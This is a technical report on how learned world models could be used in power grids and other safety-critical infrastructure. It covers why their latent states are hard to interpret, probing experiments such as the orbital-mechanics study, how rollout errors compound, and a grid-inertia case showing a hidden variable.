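# Interpretability and Validation of Learned World Models in Safety-Critical Infrastructure

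## What a learned world model is and how infrastructure might use one

A learned world model is a machine-learning system that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. Engineers train it on records of the environment, such as meter readings, video and logs of past control actions, instead of writing its rules by hand. Given the current state of a power grid and a proposed change in one generator's output, a world model might predict the load on every line over the next several minutes. An operator or automatic controller could then compare several such changes before making any of them.

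The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people carry a mental "small-scale model" of reality and try actions on it before they act. In 1990, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the idea to neural networks in a control system with two parts. One part chose actions, and the other, the world model, learned to predict the next input from earlier inputs and actions. Modern work on world models dates from 2018, when David Ha and Schmidhuber built a system that compressed each 64-by-64-pixel video frame into 32 numbers and learned how those numbers changed over time. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), describes how Ha and Schmidhuber could train an agent entirely inside this learned imitation of a task and then transfer it to the task itself.

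### From sensor readings to a prediction

The *state* of an environment is everything that is true of it at one moment. On a grid, this includes every voltage and current, the temperature of every conductor, and the setting of every relay. An *observation* is the part of the state that sensors report, an *action* is what an operator or controller does, and the *transition* is the process by which one state and one action lead to the next state. Because sensors never report the full state, a world model uses a *latent state* instead, which is a list of numbers that summarises the observations so far.

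The summary has to cover past readings as well as the latest one. A single reading can show that a line is carrying too much current, but not how long it has been overloaded, which affects when automatic protection will disconnect the line.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, write the model in two parts. Slightly shortened, they are:

$$z_t = e_\theta(h_t), \qquad h_t = (o_{\le t},\, a_{<t})$$

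$$p_\theta(z_{t+1},\, o_{t+1} \mid z_t,\, a_t)$$

The encoder $e$ turns the history $h_t$ (all observations $o$ up to time $t$ and all actions $a$ before it) into the latent state $z_t$. The second line predicts how probable each next latent state and observation is, given the present latent state and the chosen action. The prediction is a probability distribution because the same action can have more than one outcome. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. The full version also predicts a reward, a safety cost and whether the process ends.

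On a power grid, the encoder would calculate the latent state from recent meter readings and control actions. A planner would supply a candidate action, such as cutting one generator's output by 20 megawatts. The prediction part would then use the latent state and the candidate action to calculate the latent state for the next moment. Some models also have a decoder, which converts a latent state into expected meter readings. During training, an algorithm compares predictions with what the meters recorded next and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference.

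In a *rollout*, the model predicts repeatedly for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. After the first step, it predicts each latent state from the one it predicted before and the next action. It receives no new measurements after the start, so any error in one step becomes part of the input to the next.

### What comes out, and what a person can check

World models differ considerably in their outputs, and the type of output determines how much a person can inspect. The main families follow Wang and colleagues' grouping, with joint-embedding models added. These families overlap. For example, one system may combine a latent state, a video decoder and a map of occupied space.

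| Family | Output | What a person can inspect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent state-space | Next latent state, often with a reward | Little directly; images if there is a decoder | Dreamer |
| Task-oriented | Reward, long-run value, preferred action | Scores and choices, with no picture of the environment | MuZero |
| Video-generating | Future images or video | The video | Genie 3 |
| Object or occupancy based | Positions of objects, or which parts of space will be full | Geometry, distances, free space | OccWorld |
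| Joint-embedding | An abstract representation of the future observation | Almost nothing without an added decoder or probe | V-JEPA 2 |

(A probe is a small model trained to read a known quantity, such as velocity, from another model's internal activations.)

Latent models such as Dreamer, which trains agents on imagined sequences, became popular because calculating a short list of numbers takes far less computation than calculating a full picture, so an agent can try many more futures with the same computing power. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, goes further and never reconstructs what it observes. It reached superhuman level in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by predicting only reward, value and choice of move. The result captures everything that matters in a board game, but it may not on a power grid. Wang and colleagues note more generally that two histories can be equivalent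 for predicting reward and still differ in a variable needed to choose between safe actions.

Anyone can watch a video-generating model's output and be too easily persuaded by it, but a convincing picture is weak evidence of correct physics. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford University policy brief (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), reports that Genie 3, Google DeepMind's generator of explorable scenes, kept a scene coherent for only a few minutes at its 2025 release before objects began to shift or vanish. Occupancy models make predictions that are easier to check. OccWorld, for example, predicts which parts of the three-dimensional space around a vehicle will be full, and engineers can compare those predictions with later measurements. Such models can still miss rare objects and whatever is hidden behind something else.

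Yann LeCun, the AI researcher who proposed joint-embedding models, argues that rebuilding every pixel wastes a model's capacity on irrelevant detail, and that a model should predict only an abstract representation. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, agrees that exact reconstruction is the wrong final goal but defends it as a way to trace what a compressed representation has failed to preserve. This is a reasonable defence for a system that an operator or regulator must examine, because without a decoder to reconstruct the input, an engineer needs some other tool to detect when the model has dropped a fact the operator depends on.

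### Neighbouring terms and a disputed boundary

A conventional physics simulator also predicts what an action will do, but its developers wrote the equations and can state the assumptions under which those equations hold. A learned simulator rests on assumptions about its training data and about how well the model generalises beyond that data. A digital twin represents one particular asset, such as a substation, and stays synchronised with it through live data, while a world model may learn regularities that apply to many assets. Unlike a language model, which predicts what comes next in text, a world model predicts how an environment may change when someone acts on it. These categories can overlap. A learned model can serve as the engine of a digital twin, and Wang and colleagues count a learned simulator as a world model if its predictions inform decisions.

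The term "world model" has no agreed definition. In *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (World Labs, 2026), Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of the company World Labs, sorts the systems called world models by their output. *Renderers* output images for people to look at. *Simulators* output state, meaning geometry and physics that a computer program can work with. *Planners* output actions. The scheme is easier to understand than to apply. Li's essay presents Marble, a World Labs product, as a first move into simulation, while the Stanford brief she co-wrote lists it among the renderers.

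The Physical Intelligence Team objects that the taxonomy classifies outputs without specifying what the internal model is, since a single representation could yield images, states or actions depending on the query. They define a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under finite computing resources. Wang and colleagues distinguish a world model, which maps a state and an action to consequences, from a *policy*, which maps information to actions, so a planner alone does not count as a world model. They keep the two separate even where one network does both jobs, because unsafe behaviour can start in the prediction, in the objective or in the choice of action. Of the three approaches, theirs is the most useful for infrastructure, because investigators need to know after an incident whether the forecast was wrong or whether a controller chose badly on a correct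 forecast.

Definitions also differ on whether a world model must take actions as input. Zidan and colleagues require action inputs, multi-step rollout, and use in some decision. GraphCast, a learned weather model that repeatedly predicts the next state of the global atmosphere, would not qualify because it takes no actions as input. The Physical Intelligence Team treats GraphCast as a scientific simulator that falls short of an "agentic" world model. A broad definition that includes such forecasters suits infrastructure better because grid operators act on weather forecasts, and a forecast error can do as much harm as an error about the effect of operating a switch.

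### Three uses: planning, training and testing

A world model can guide decisions in live operation, provide the setting in which another system learns, or serve as the test that another system must pass. The same model could do all three, but its errors would reach the physical world by a different route in each role.

In **live planning**, a controller queries the model while the real system runs. *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (Liu and Tian, 2026) shows how this might work on a grid. A cascading failure starts when the loss of one line pushes its power onto neighbouring lines, which overload and disconnect in turn. After an initial outage, the controller lists the permitted actions: do nothing, shift generation between plants, or reconnect a line. The model predicts five steps ahead for each option. The controller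 ranks the predictions first by whether the grid fails altogether, then by whether a cascade follows, then by the highest line loading. It carries out only the best first action, observes the result and starts again.

To train the model, Liu and Tian replayed 2,860 situations under an average of eight actions each, which gave 22,880 branches that differed only in the first action. This method needs a simulator because nobody can rewind a real grid to try a second action, and they used Grid2Op. In closed-loop tests, total failures fell from 53.3% of runs with no intervention to 12.2%, and cascades fell from 51.1% to 7.8%, though no intervention is a weak baseline. When they removed the action from the input, the model's rankings of generation shifts dropped to about chance, which is good evidence that it had learned what actions do. Its predictions of the number of disconnected lines were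 too unreliable for ranking, so they left that number out of the safety criterion. The most important limitation is that the training data and the tests came from the same simulator, so performance on a real grid is unknown.

Some research models aim to transfer from one grid to another, as in *Extending Grid Foundation Models for Phasor-Domain Dynamic Simulation* (2026), or to predict from a short stretch of measurements, as in *Predicting Power-System Dynamic Trajectories with Foundation Models* (2026). Utilities and laboratories are closer to using learned models in planning studies, where an engineer has time to check the answer. Southern California Edison has tried one for analysing requests to connect new customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ThinkLabs AI Teams with Southern California Edison to Explore AI-Powered Solutions* (2026), which appears to be the companies' own account.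 Brookhaven National Laboratory is developing another to screen sites for large new loads such as data centres, according to R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*. Both models estimate power flows for many scenarios and count as world models only under a loose definition.

Using a world model for live planning in life-safety decisions is still a proposal. Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that would let a wildfire commander test an evacuation plan before ordering it, using a world model that combines forecasts for roads, hospitals and the power grid.

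In **training**, a policy practises on rollouts from the world model. The finished policy may never query the model again, but it can keep biases it absorbed during training, so an inspector who examined only the deployed controller could miss the origin of a fault. Zhang and colleagues describe a life-safety use, also hypothetical, in which a robot must cross a leak in a chemical plant where visibility is poor and turning the wrong valve would be serious. The robot cannot learn by trial and error in a real leak, which makes a learned substitute appealing.

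In **testing**, the world model generates situations and someone scores how another system responds. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, already uses its Waymo World Model to generate simulated driving scenes, including events too rare to collect on the road. This role is different from steering a taxi in traffic.

The value of such a test depends on how independent the model is of the system under test. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. A vehicle trained in this model may learn to drive too fast, and will still score well if its developer also tests it in that model.

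### Two senses of "black box", and three kinds of evidence

People call a model a black box when they can see its outputs but not how it produces them. This can happen for two unrelated reasons. Even the developers of a learned model may be unable to interpret it, because training produced its parameters and nobody assigned them a meaning. Or a vendor may keep the model secret. Zhang and colleagues describe an agency that wants to buy a self-driving shuttle, but the most useful simulator for checking the shuttle belongs to the vendor because it depends on proprietary details of the sensors and known failures. The agency may then be unable to tell a sound vehicle from one that performs well only under conditions the vendor selected.

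A contract or a law can force a vendor to hand over a learned model's parameters, but the recipient may then have millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Disclosure would be enough for a short program with a few fixed thresholds, which people could read once its owner released it.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can tell what a model's internal quantities stand for and how they produce its predictions. For instance, an engineer might discover that one number in a grid model's latent state rises and falls with the grid's frequency.

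Validation means showing, with evidence from the real system, that a model is accurate enough for a stated use. For a grid model, this could mean comparing predicted and measured line loads across the conditions in which operators intend to rely on it. Even a secret model can be validated this way if an independent party can run it and choose the test cases.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model or program has a stated property for every input in a stated set. For example, it might prove that, for all loads within given limits, a 1% change in one meter reading never moves the predicted voltage by more than a fixed amount. Testing cannot establish this because it checks only a sample of the inputs.

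Understanding a model, testing it against measurements, and proving something about its behavior cannot replace one another. An engineer may understand a model completely and conclude that it is wrong. A model may match a year of measurements for reasons nobody can explain, then fail in a type of storm that did not occur that year. The proof about the meter reading covers only how the model's output responds to its input, so it would hold even if every predicted voltage were wrong.

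## Why the internal state of a world model is hard to read

An engineer with full access to a world model can print its latent state at every time step, but the printout may be a list of 192 numbers with no names or units. Training may have mixed the quantity the engineer wants with others in the list, or removed it. A model can also learn to predict almost perfectly without using the law that governs the physical system.

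### Training does not fix what the numbers mean

Training selects for correct predictions, so any internal description that yields the same predictions does equally well. Suppose a model consists of an encoder $e$, a transition $f$ that calculates the next latent state, and a decoder $d$. Let $T$ be any invertible map, meaning one that another map can undo exactly. A second model stores $z' = T(z)$ wherever the first stores $z$, and its parts are:

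$$e'(h) = T(e(h)), \qquad f'(z', a) = T\big(f(T^{-1}(z'), a)\big), \qquad d'(z') = d(T^{-1}(z'))$$

The new transition undoes $T$, applies the old transition, and applies $T$ again. The new decoder undoes $T$ before decoding. The changes cancel out, so both models give the same prediction after any number of steps, and no test of their predictions can distinguish them.

Take a train moving at constant speed, with a model that predicts one second ahead. The first model stores the train's position $x$ in metres past a signal and its velocity $v$ in metres per second. Its transition adds $v$ to $x$ and leaves $v$ alone. The second model stores a rotated mixture of the two:

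$$u = 0.8x - 0.6v, \qquad w = 0.6x + 0.8v$$

The second model's transition is $u_{next} = 0.52u + 0.64w$ and $w_{next} = -0.36u + 1.48w$, and its decoder calculates position as $0.8u + 0.6w$. For a train 20 metres past the signal and moving at 5 metres per second, the first model stores (20, 5) and then (25, 5). The second stores (13, 16) and then (17, 19), which decodes to the same 25 metres. Neither of its numbers is a position or a velocity. A stationary train 16.25 metres past the signal also has $u = 13$, so an alarm based on $u$ alone could not distinguish the two trains.

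Developers' choices narrow the options somewhat. For instance, a penalty on large latent values rules out a map that stretches the numbers, but not one that rotates them, because rotation leaves their overall magnitude unchanged. Two training runs on the same data can therefore produce different mixtures, so an engineer who has labelled the numbers in one version of a model cannot assume that the labels hold after retraining.

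A rotation is also the easy case, because a linear probe, which can only calculate weighted sums, would learn from examples that $-0.6u + 0.8w$ gives back the velocity. Other maps are nonlinear, and no weighted sum can undo them. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) compares two models of a scene in which an agent moves a block. A linear probe read the block's angle more accurately from the older model, but a small neural network, which can undo some nonlinear maps, read it more accurately from the newer one. An engineer with only the linear probe would have wrongly concluded that the older model had kept more information about the angle.

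The result of probing a model's internal state for a quantity depends partly on how the engineer expresses that quantity. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points to earlier work on models of the board game Othello, where probes gave different results depending on whether researchers described the board in the standard way or inverted it according to whose turn it was. Power engineers have a similar choice, since they can write an alternating voltage as a magnitude and an angle or as two perpendicular components. A linear probe might find one pair and miss the other, although both contain the same information.

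### One quantity, many units

The rotation spread the train's velocity over two numbers, but a larger model can spread a velocity over hundreds. *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026) uses a simulated world of two moving objects. Eight numbers describe this world completely: two position coordinates and two velocity components for each object. The model's internal state has 192 numbers. In an earlier experiment, Chen and Liu looked for the smallest change to this state that would alter an object's velocity and redirect the model's predictions for the next 12 steps. The smallest change that worked combined four directions, each a pattern of weights across the 192 numbers. They had to fit the four directions separately for each trained copy of the model.

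Inspecting a model one unit at a time is therefore unreliable. Switching off a unit may change little because other units carry most of the same quantity, and watching a unit may mislead because it can contribute to several quantities at once. This report later covers measurements of how widely motion variables spread in large video models, along with the methods for explaining a trained model.

### What training throws away

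Mixing and spreading leave the information in the latent state, where a good enough probe could find it. Compression can remove it for good. Wang and colleagues distinguish a state that is sufficient for the task from one that is sufficient for safety. With $r$ for the future reward, $c$ for the future safety cost and $h_t$ for the full history, the two conditions are:

$$\text{task:}\quad p(r \mid z_t, a_t) = p(r \mid h_t, a_t) \qquad\qquad \text{safety:}\quad p(c \mid z_t, a_t) = p(c \mid h_t, a_t)$$

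The task condition holds if adding the rest of the history to the latent state would not improve the prediction of reward. The safety condition requires the same for predictions of harm, under every action the controller may take. A model can meet the task condition and still fail the safety condition.

Suppose a grid model learns to predict the cost of generation. On two afternoons a transformer carries the same load at the same cost, but on one of them hours of heavy use have brought its windings close to their temperature limit. If winding temperature never affected cost in the training records, the encoder can assign both afternoons the same latent state. Adding another 20 megawatts would damage the transformer only on the afternoon when its windings are hot, but the model predicts the same outcome for both. A probe cannot recover the winding temperature from the latent state, because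 that state is the same on both afternoons.

Developers can also train the model to predict safety cost, but this helps only if the records include enough cases of harm for the model to learn what precedes it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed set of training data. A well-run grid has few failures to record, so its data gives the model few examples to learn from.

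Vafa and colleagues found a related effect in Othello. They took models trained only to predict the next move and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true boards. The models had recovered enough of the board to determine the legal next moves, which was all their original training required. This suggests that the training objective had determined which differences between boards mattered, though it doesn't prove that the models' internal state had lost all information about the rest of the board.

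### Why joint-embedding models leave less to inspect

A joint-embedding model produces no picture that someone could compare with what happened. Tran (2026) explains in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* that the video version hides blocks of a scene during training and predicts a list of numbers that summarises each hidden part, without reconstructing the footage. Training compares this list with the one the encoder calculates from the real footage. Both lists are in the model's own coordinates, so even the error has no physical units. An operator can interpret an error of 5 megawatts in a predicted line load, but not an error of 0.1 between two latent states.

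Tran calls these models inherently opaque and writes that when one fails, "there is no output to examine, only the consequence". She adds that they discard irrelevant information by design, and that the training objective determines what counts as irrelevant. She is right about the missing output, but "opaque" is too strong if it means that nothing can be learned from a model's internal state. *PhyLatent* (2026) reports that, in a simulated task, a linear probe accounted for 74% of the variation in the physical state when applied to an existing joint-embedding model, and 87% when applied to one whose training had included related physical targets.

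Training the probe requires examples whose true state is already known. When it was trained on 1% of the examples, its figures fell to 27% and 61%. If a linear probe fails to account for a quarter of the variation, the model may have discarded that information or may encode it nonlinearly. *PhyLatent* also cautions that a state from which a probe can read physical quantities may not work well for planning.

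Engineers could train a decoder to turn the latent state into images after training the world model. The images make failures easier to discuss, but a decoder can fill in missing information with whatever was typical in its training data. If the latent state no longer represents a worker standing beside a machine, the decoder may produce a plausible image of an empty floor.

### One step does not explain a trajectory

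Even a complete explanation of one prediction step would leave the rollout unexplained. A rollout applies the same transition again and again, and the effect of a small change at the start depends on every state along the way:

$$\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial z_0} = J_{k-1} J_{k-2} \cdots J_1 J_0$$

Each $J$ is a Jacobian matrix, a table of how much each number in the next state changes when a number in the present state changes slightly. An explanation of one step describes only one factor in this product, and the other factors differ because they are evaluated at different states. On a power grid, for example, a small rise in load may have almost no effect for four steps and then push a line past the limit at which protection disconnects it. This problem is separate from the growth of error over a rollout and would remain even if every prediction were exact.

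Chen and Liu altered a model's internal state along the four directions that control velocity, then let the model run for 12 steps without new observations. After one step, only 0.8% to 13.7% of the change, measured by its squared size, still lay along those directions. An engineer who had labelled them "velocity" and kept watching only them would have missed most of the change.

However, the change had moved in an orderly way. The researchers used the Jacobians to calculate where the four directions should have gone, and these calculated directions captured 87% to 97% of the change after one step and 88% to 98% after twelve. An engineer can therefore follow a quantity through a rollout, but needs the model's internal derivatives and must repeat the calculation for each trajectory. These results come from a very small simulated world, and even there the linear approximation left substantial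 errors when the researchers applied it to the full change rather than a small one.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong law

Johannes Kepler predicted planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitational force that also applied to problems Kepler's geometry could not address. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

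They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and one to ten planets, and recorded positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins, which turned each position into a pair of tokens, or items from a fixed vocabulary. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next token. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in solar systems it had not seen. When it predicted 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet stayed where it was. The model takes no actions as input, so it is a world model only in the broad sense that includes weather forecasting models.

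#### The inductive bias probe

A few examples are usually consistent with many different rules, and a learning system's *inductive bias* is its tendency to settle on some of these rules rather than others. The researchers' *inductive bias probe* measures this tendency. It takes a trained model, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on a small artificial dataset $D$ whose answers depend only on the true physical state, and records its answers $m_D$ for new inputs. It then repeats this with many datasets. For a system with a finite number of states and yes-or-no answers, the two scores are:

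$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m_D(X) = m_D(X') \mid \phi(X) = \phi(X')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(m_D(X) = m_D(X') \mid \phi(X) \neq \phi(X')\big)$$

Here $\phi(X)$ is the true state behind input $X$. R-IB is high if inputs with the same state receive the same answer, and D-IB is high if inputs with different states often receive different answers. A model needs both, since one that always answers "yes" would have a perfect R-IB. When R-IB was rescaled so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703, no better than the 0.708 of an untrained copy, although nearly all its moves were legal.

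Planetary states vary continuously, so Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer trained on orbits with an "oracle", a reference model that receives the true masses, relative positions and velocities. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the transformer on 100 examples each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

#### The force experiment

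Vafa and colleagues then tested one quantity directly. They fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, supplying 1% of the true force vectors, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated the exercise with the strength of the force across 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The true law is $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned:

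$$F \propto \left(\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r - 0.24)}\right) + 1.45\right) \cdot \frac{1}{\frac{1}{r} + m_2}$$

Four other samples each gave a different formula, including $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not contain distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions all five times, so the procedure could find it. A second transformer, trained on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range, also failed.

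Symbolic regression returns its best fit even when the predictions are mostly error, so these formulas should not be read as laws stored in the transformer. This may also explain part of the variation between samples. The researchers acknowledge that the probe can test only a description of the world that they supply. The experiment is good evidence that the fine-tuned model did not use Newton's law, but much weaker evidence about what the original model contained, because fine-tuning had changed the parameters.

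#### Two replies

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the fine-tuning destroyed what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbital experiment but froze the trained model and fitted only a linear probe. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's force predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached 0.45, so the model's internal calculations had made the force easier to read. They found that the fine-tuning data contained only one value for the star's mass. Fine-tuning on this data weakened the internal traces of speed and distance but left those of mass intact.

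Their result is a serious objection, though 0.91 probably overstates the probe's performance slightly, because they chose which layer to read by comparing layers on the same 50 test sets. The probe's average error was still about 25%. Their work on fluids shows that fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction. In a simulated supernova, where the original model had predicted badly, a frozen probe for energy had an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18%, which would have made the original model look capable even though it learned to estimate energy only during fine-tuning.

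Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original model failed and attribute the failure to its design. The model divided space into 7,000 bins, so neighbouring positions began training as unrelated tokens. In the released model, a linear probe of these tokens accounted for only 86% of the variation in position, and a model that cannot locate two bodies precisely cannot calculate the distance between them. Internò and colleagues probed a deeper layer of their own copy, so the two findings do not contradict each other. Liu and colleagues then trained new models on continuous coordinates and added some noise to make long rollouts stable.

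What these models learned depended on how much of the past they received. When the input was the last 100 positions, a linear probe recovered 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions and about 90% of the variation in the force. When the input was only the last two positions, it recovered about 90% for the ellipse and 99.9% for the force. The model with the longer history, which fitted ellipses, made more accurate long-range predictions, so a developer who selected models by that accuracy would have chosen the one that represented force less well.

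Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would cope better with situations unlike its training data. Their setup was simpler than the original, with a single time interval, and their probes worked only because they knew which quantities to look for. Knowing what to look for is harder for a grid engineer, because nobody has a short list of the laws that govern thousands of interacting devices.

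The disagreement arises partly because the two probes test different things. A frozen probe tests whether someone can read a quantity from the model, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the model builds on that quantity when it learns something new. A model could pass the first test and fail the second. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) uses the orbital study to argue that the main obstacle is models that never learn the underlying mechanism, rather than interpretation. The frozen-probe result makes the orbital study a weaker example than the paper acknowledges, but it doesn't undermine the broader point that interpreting a model means learning about the model, not about the world.

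### Is a world model easier to audit than a direct policy?

Even if its internal state is hard to read, a world model is arguably more transparent than a direct policy, which maps observations straight to actions. If a direct policy orders a generator to cut output by 20 megawatts, an engineer sees only the order. A controller with a world model also outputs its predictions of what would follow from that order and from each alternative. Liu and Tian's grid controller, for example, ranked its options using predictions that an engineer can understand without knowing anything about the latent state.

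This advantage applies to the model's predictions, not its internal state, and only under certain conditions. The predictions must be in physical terms, which excludes a model that outputs only a reward or an abstract representation. The deployed controller must also use them, so a policy that used a world model's rollouts only for training is as hard to audit as any other direct policy. Wang and colleagues describe a growing group of hybrid systems in which one network predicts both the future and the action, which makes the forecast harder to separate from the decision. An engineer shown a forecast from such a system would need evidence that it had influenced the action.

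The last condition is that someone checks the predictions against events, but measurements from the grid cover only the actions the controller took. If the model wrongly predicts that a safe action would cause a blackout, the controller avoids the action, so no measurement exposes the mistake.

Some developers go further and make claims about the internal state itself. Tran reports that Nabla, a clinical AI company, has partnered with AMI Labs, a world-model developer that Yann LeCun co-founded. She describes their planned systems as reasoning over "an explicit, traceable internal state". Nabla says this would create a clear audit trail and allow regulators to approve more autonomous clinical tools. Tran describes these capabilities as a long-term aspiration, and in the same primer she calls joint-embedding models, the type LeCun advocates, inherently opaque.

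Whether both descriptions can be true depends on what "traceable" means. A system can save every latent state, action and prediction, and investigators could then replay an incident exactly. Such a log is useful, and many direct policies could keep a similar one. But a regulator cannot tell from the saved numbers alone whether the system had registered a patient's falling blood pressure. To support the claim that it had, the developer would have to name the quantity, show that a probe reads it accurately in patients outside the training data and throughout a rollout, and show that changing it inside the model changes the prediction as clinicians would expect. Assigning meanings to parts of the latent state before training would give the developer a better starting point, but the model would need the same tests.

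## How a wrong prediction becomes a physical failure

A wrong prediction does no damage until a person or a machine acts on it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot approaching an obstacle hidden behind something else. If the robot's latent state no longer encodes the obstacle's location, the model may predict a clear path and the planner may choose it. A delay in carrying out commands may then leave the robot too little time to stop.

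The robot could hit the obstacle only if the prediction was wrong about something that affected the choice of path and nothing else could stop the robot in time. Many errors meet neither condition. For example, if a power line runs at half its capacity, a grid model could misjudge its load by several percent all year without causing harm.

### How errors grow over a rollout

This derivation shows how far a rollout can drift from reality when errors carry over from each step to the next. Let $s_k$ be the real state after $k$ steps, $\hat s_k$ the predicted state, and $E_k$ the distance between them. Let $f$ be the real system's transition function and $\hat f$ the model's, both applied to the same sequence of actions.

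The derivation needs two assumptions. Starting from any real state, one step of the model must land within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth. And if the model starts from two different states, one step must multiply the distance between them by no more than $L$. The error after the next step then has two parts, the old error after stretching and the new error:

$$E_{k+1} \le \|\hat f(\hat s_k) - \hat f(s_k)\| + \|\hat f(s_k) - f(s_k)\| \le L E_k + \varepsilon$$

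If the rollout starts from the correct state, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ after one step, $\varepsilon(1 + L)$ after two and $\varepsilon(1 + L + L^2)$ after three. Adding up this series gives, for any $L$ other than 1:

$$E_k \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1}$$

The table shows the bound for a one-step error of 0.01. If the state is the load on a line as a share of its limit, this error is one percentage point.

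| Stretching factor $L$ | Largest error after 20 steps | Largest error after 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1.1 | 0.57 | 4.43 |

When $L$ is 0.9, old errors shrink enough at each step that the total can never exceed 0.1. When $L$ is 1.1, the forecast may be useless after 20 steps, even though each step is just as accurate. A developer who reports only one-step accuracy therefore leaves out $L$, which operators also need to know.

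The bound is often pessimistic because it assumes that every step adds the largest possible error and that all the errors push in the same direction. If the errors were independent and random, with a typical size of 0.01, the typical error after 20 steps at $L = 1.1$ would be about 0.15, roughly a quarter of the bound. The bound also applies the largest stretching factor at every step, while a real model may stretch errors in a few directions and shrink them in most others. A controller that takes new measurements after each action never relies on the later part of a rollout for long.

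The real error can still be larger than an engineer's calculation suggests, for two reasons. First, the value of $\varepsilon$ has to hold for every real state, but tests cover only some of them. Second, grid protection disconnects a line when its load stays above a limit, so two forecasts that differ by 0.1% may fall on opposite sides of that limit, and the line is lost in only one of them. No moderate value of $L$ can bound a jump like this.

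The error from a faulty sensor reading can grow or fade in the same way. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) tested this on a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. In 200 trials, Parmar disturbed only the recurrent network's first reading, but disturbed a network without memory afresh at each step. The recurrent network's error was 2.26 times as large as the other network's after one step, about equal after two, and 2% as large after five.

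Parmar presents this as evidence that such errors persist, but the paper's definition of persistence requires a ratio well above 1 after the first step. The measured ratios instead indicate a disturbance that quickly fades. In a variant whose latent state included a random element, the ratio was only 0.65 after one step.

The fading is no reason for confidence either, because the network was untrained and its weights were still small random numbers. A trained model has to hold some information for many steps, and an error in that information could last just as long. Parmar also disturbed a debugging copy of DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, using artificial inputs. The effect was again largest at the first step, and it slightly changed the action the system chose.

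### A hidden variable on a power grid

The derivation assumed that the model is nearly right at each step. A model can meet that condition throughout its training data but fail to meet it later, if something that had been constant begins to vary.

Grid inertia is a good example. On a 50 Hz grid, the current completes 50 cycles a second, and the large generators in coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants spin in step with it. When one plant suddenly disconnects, the others supply the missing energy from their own rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Engineers describe the stored energy with the inertia constant $H$, which is the energy in the spinning machines divided by the system's rated power $S$. If $H$ is 5 seconds, the machines store enough energy to supply the rated power for 5 seconds.

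Rotational energy grows with the square of speed, so at frequency $f$ the machines hold $HS(f/f_0)^2$, where $f_0$ is the normal frequency. If the grid loses a share $\Delta P$ of its rated power, this energy drains at a rate of $\Delta P \times S$. Differentiating the energy and setting $f$ close to $f_0$ gives the initial rate of fall:

$$\text{rate of fall} = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2H}$$

Suppose the grid loses 2% of its power. With $H = 5$ seconds, the frequency starts to fall at 50 × 0.02 / 10 = 0.1 Hz per second. With $H = 2$ seconds, it falls at 0.25 Hz per second. If automatic equipment begins to disconnect customers at 49 Hz and the fall continues at its initial rate, operators have 10 seconds in the first case and 4 in the second.

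Suppose a utility trains a world model on years when $H$ stayed close to 5. The model can learn that each 1% of lost generation makes the frequency fall by 0.05 Hz per second. This rule fits all the training records and any test records that the developers set aside from the same years. But solar panels and most wind turbines connect through power electronics and add no inertia unless engineers configure them to imitate it. On a windy, sunny day with few conventional plants running, $H$ might be 2. The model still predicts 10 seconds when the actual time is 4, so a controller that relies on a reserve with a 6-second start-up time brings it in 2 seconds too late.

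Neither a larger network nor more data from the same years would fix this. Inertia never varied in the records, so the network could fit the data without representing it, and a probe would find no representation of it. In a conventional simulator, by contrast, the inertia constant $H$ is a setting that an engineer can read, question and change.

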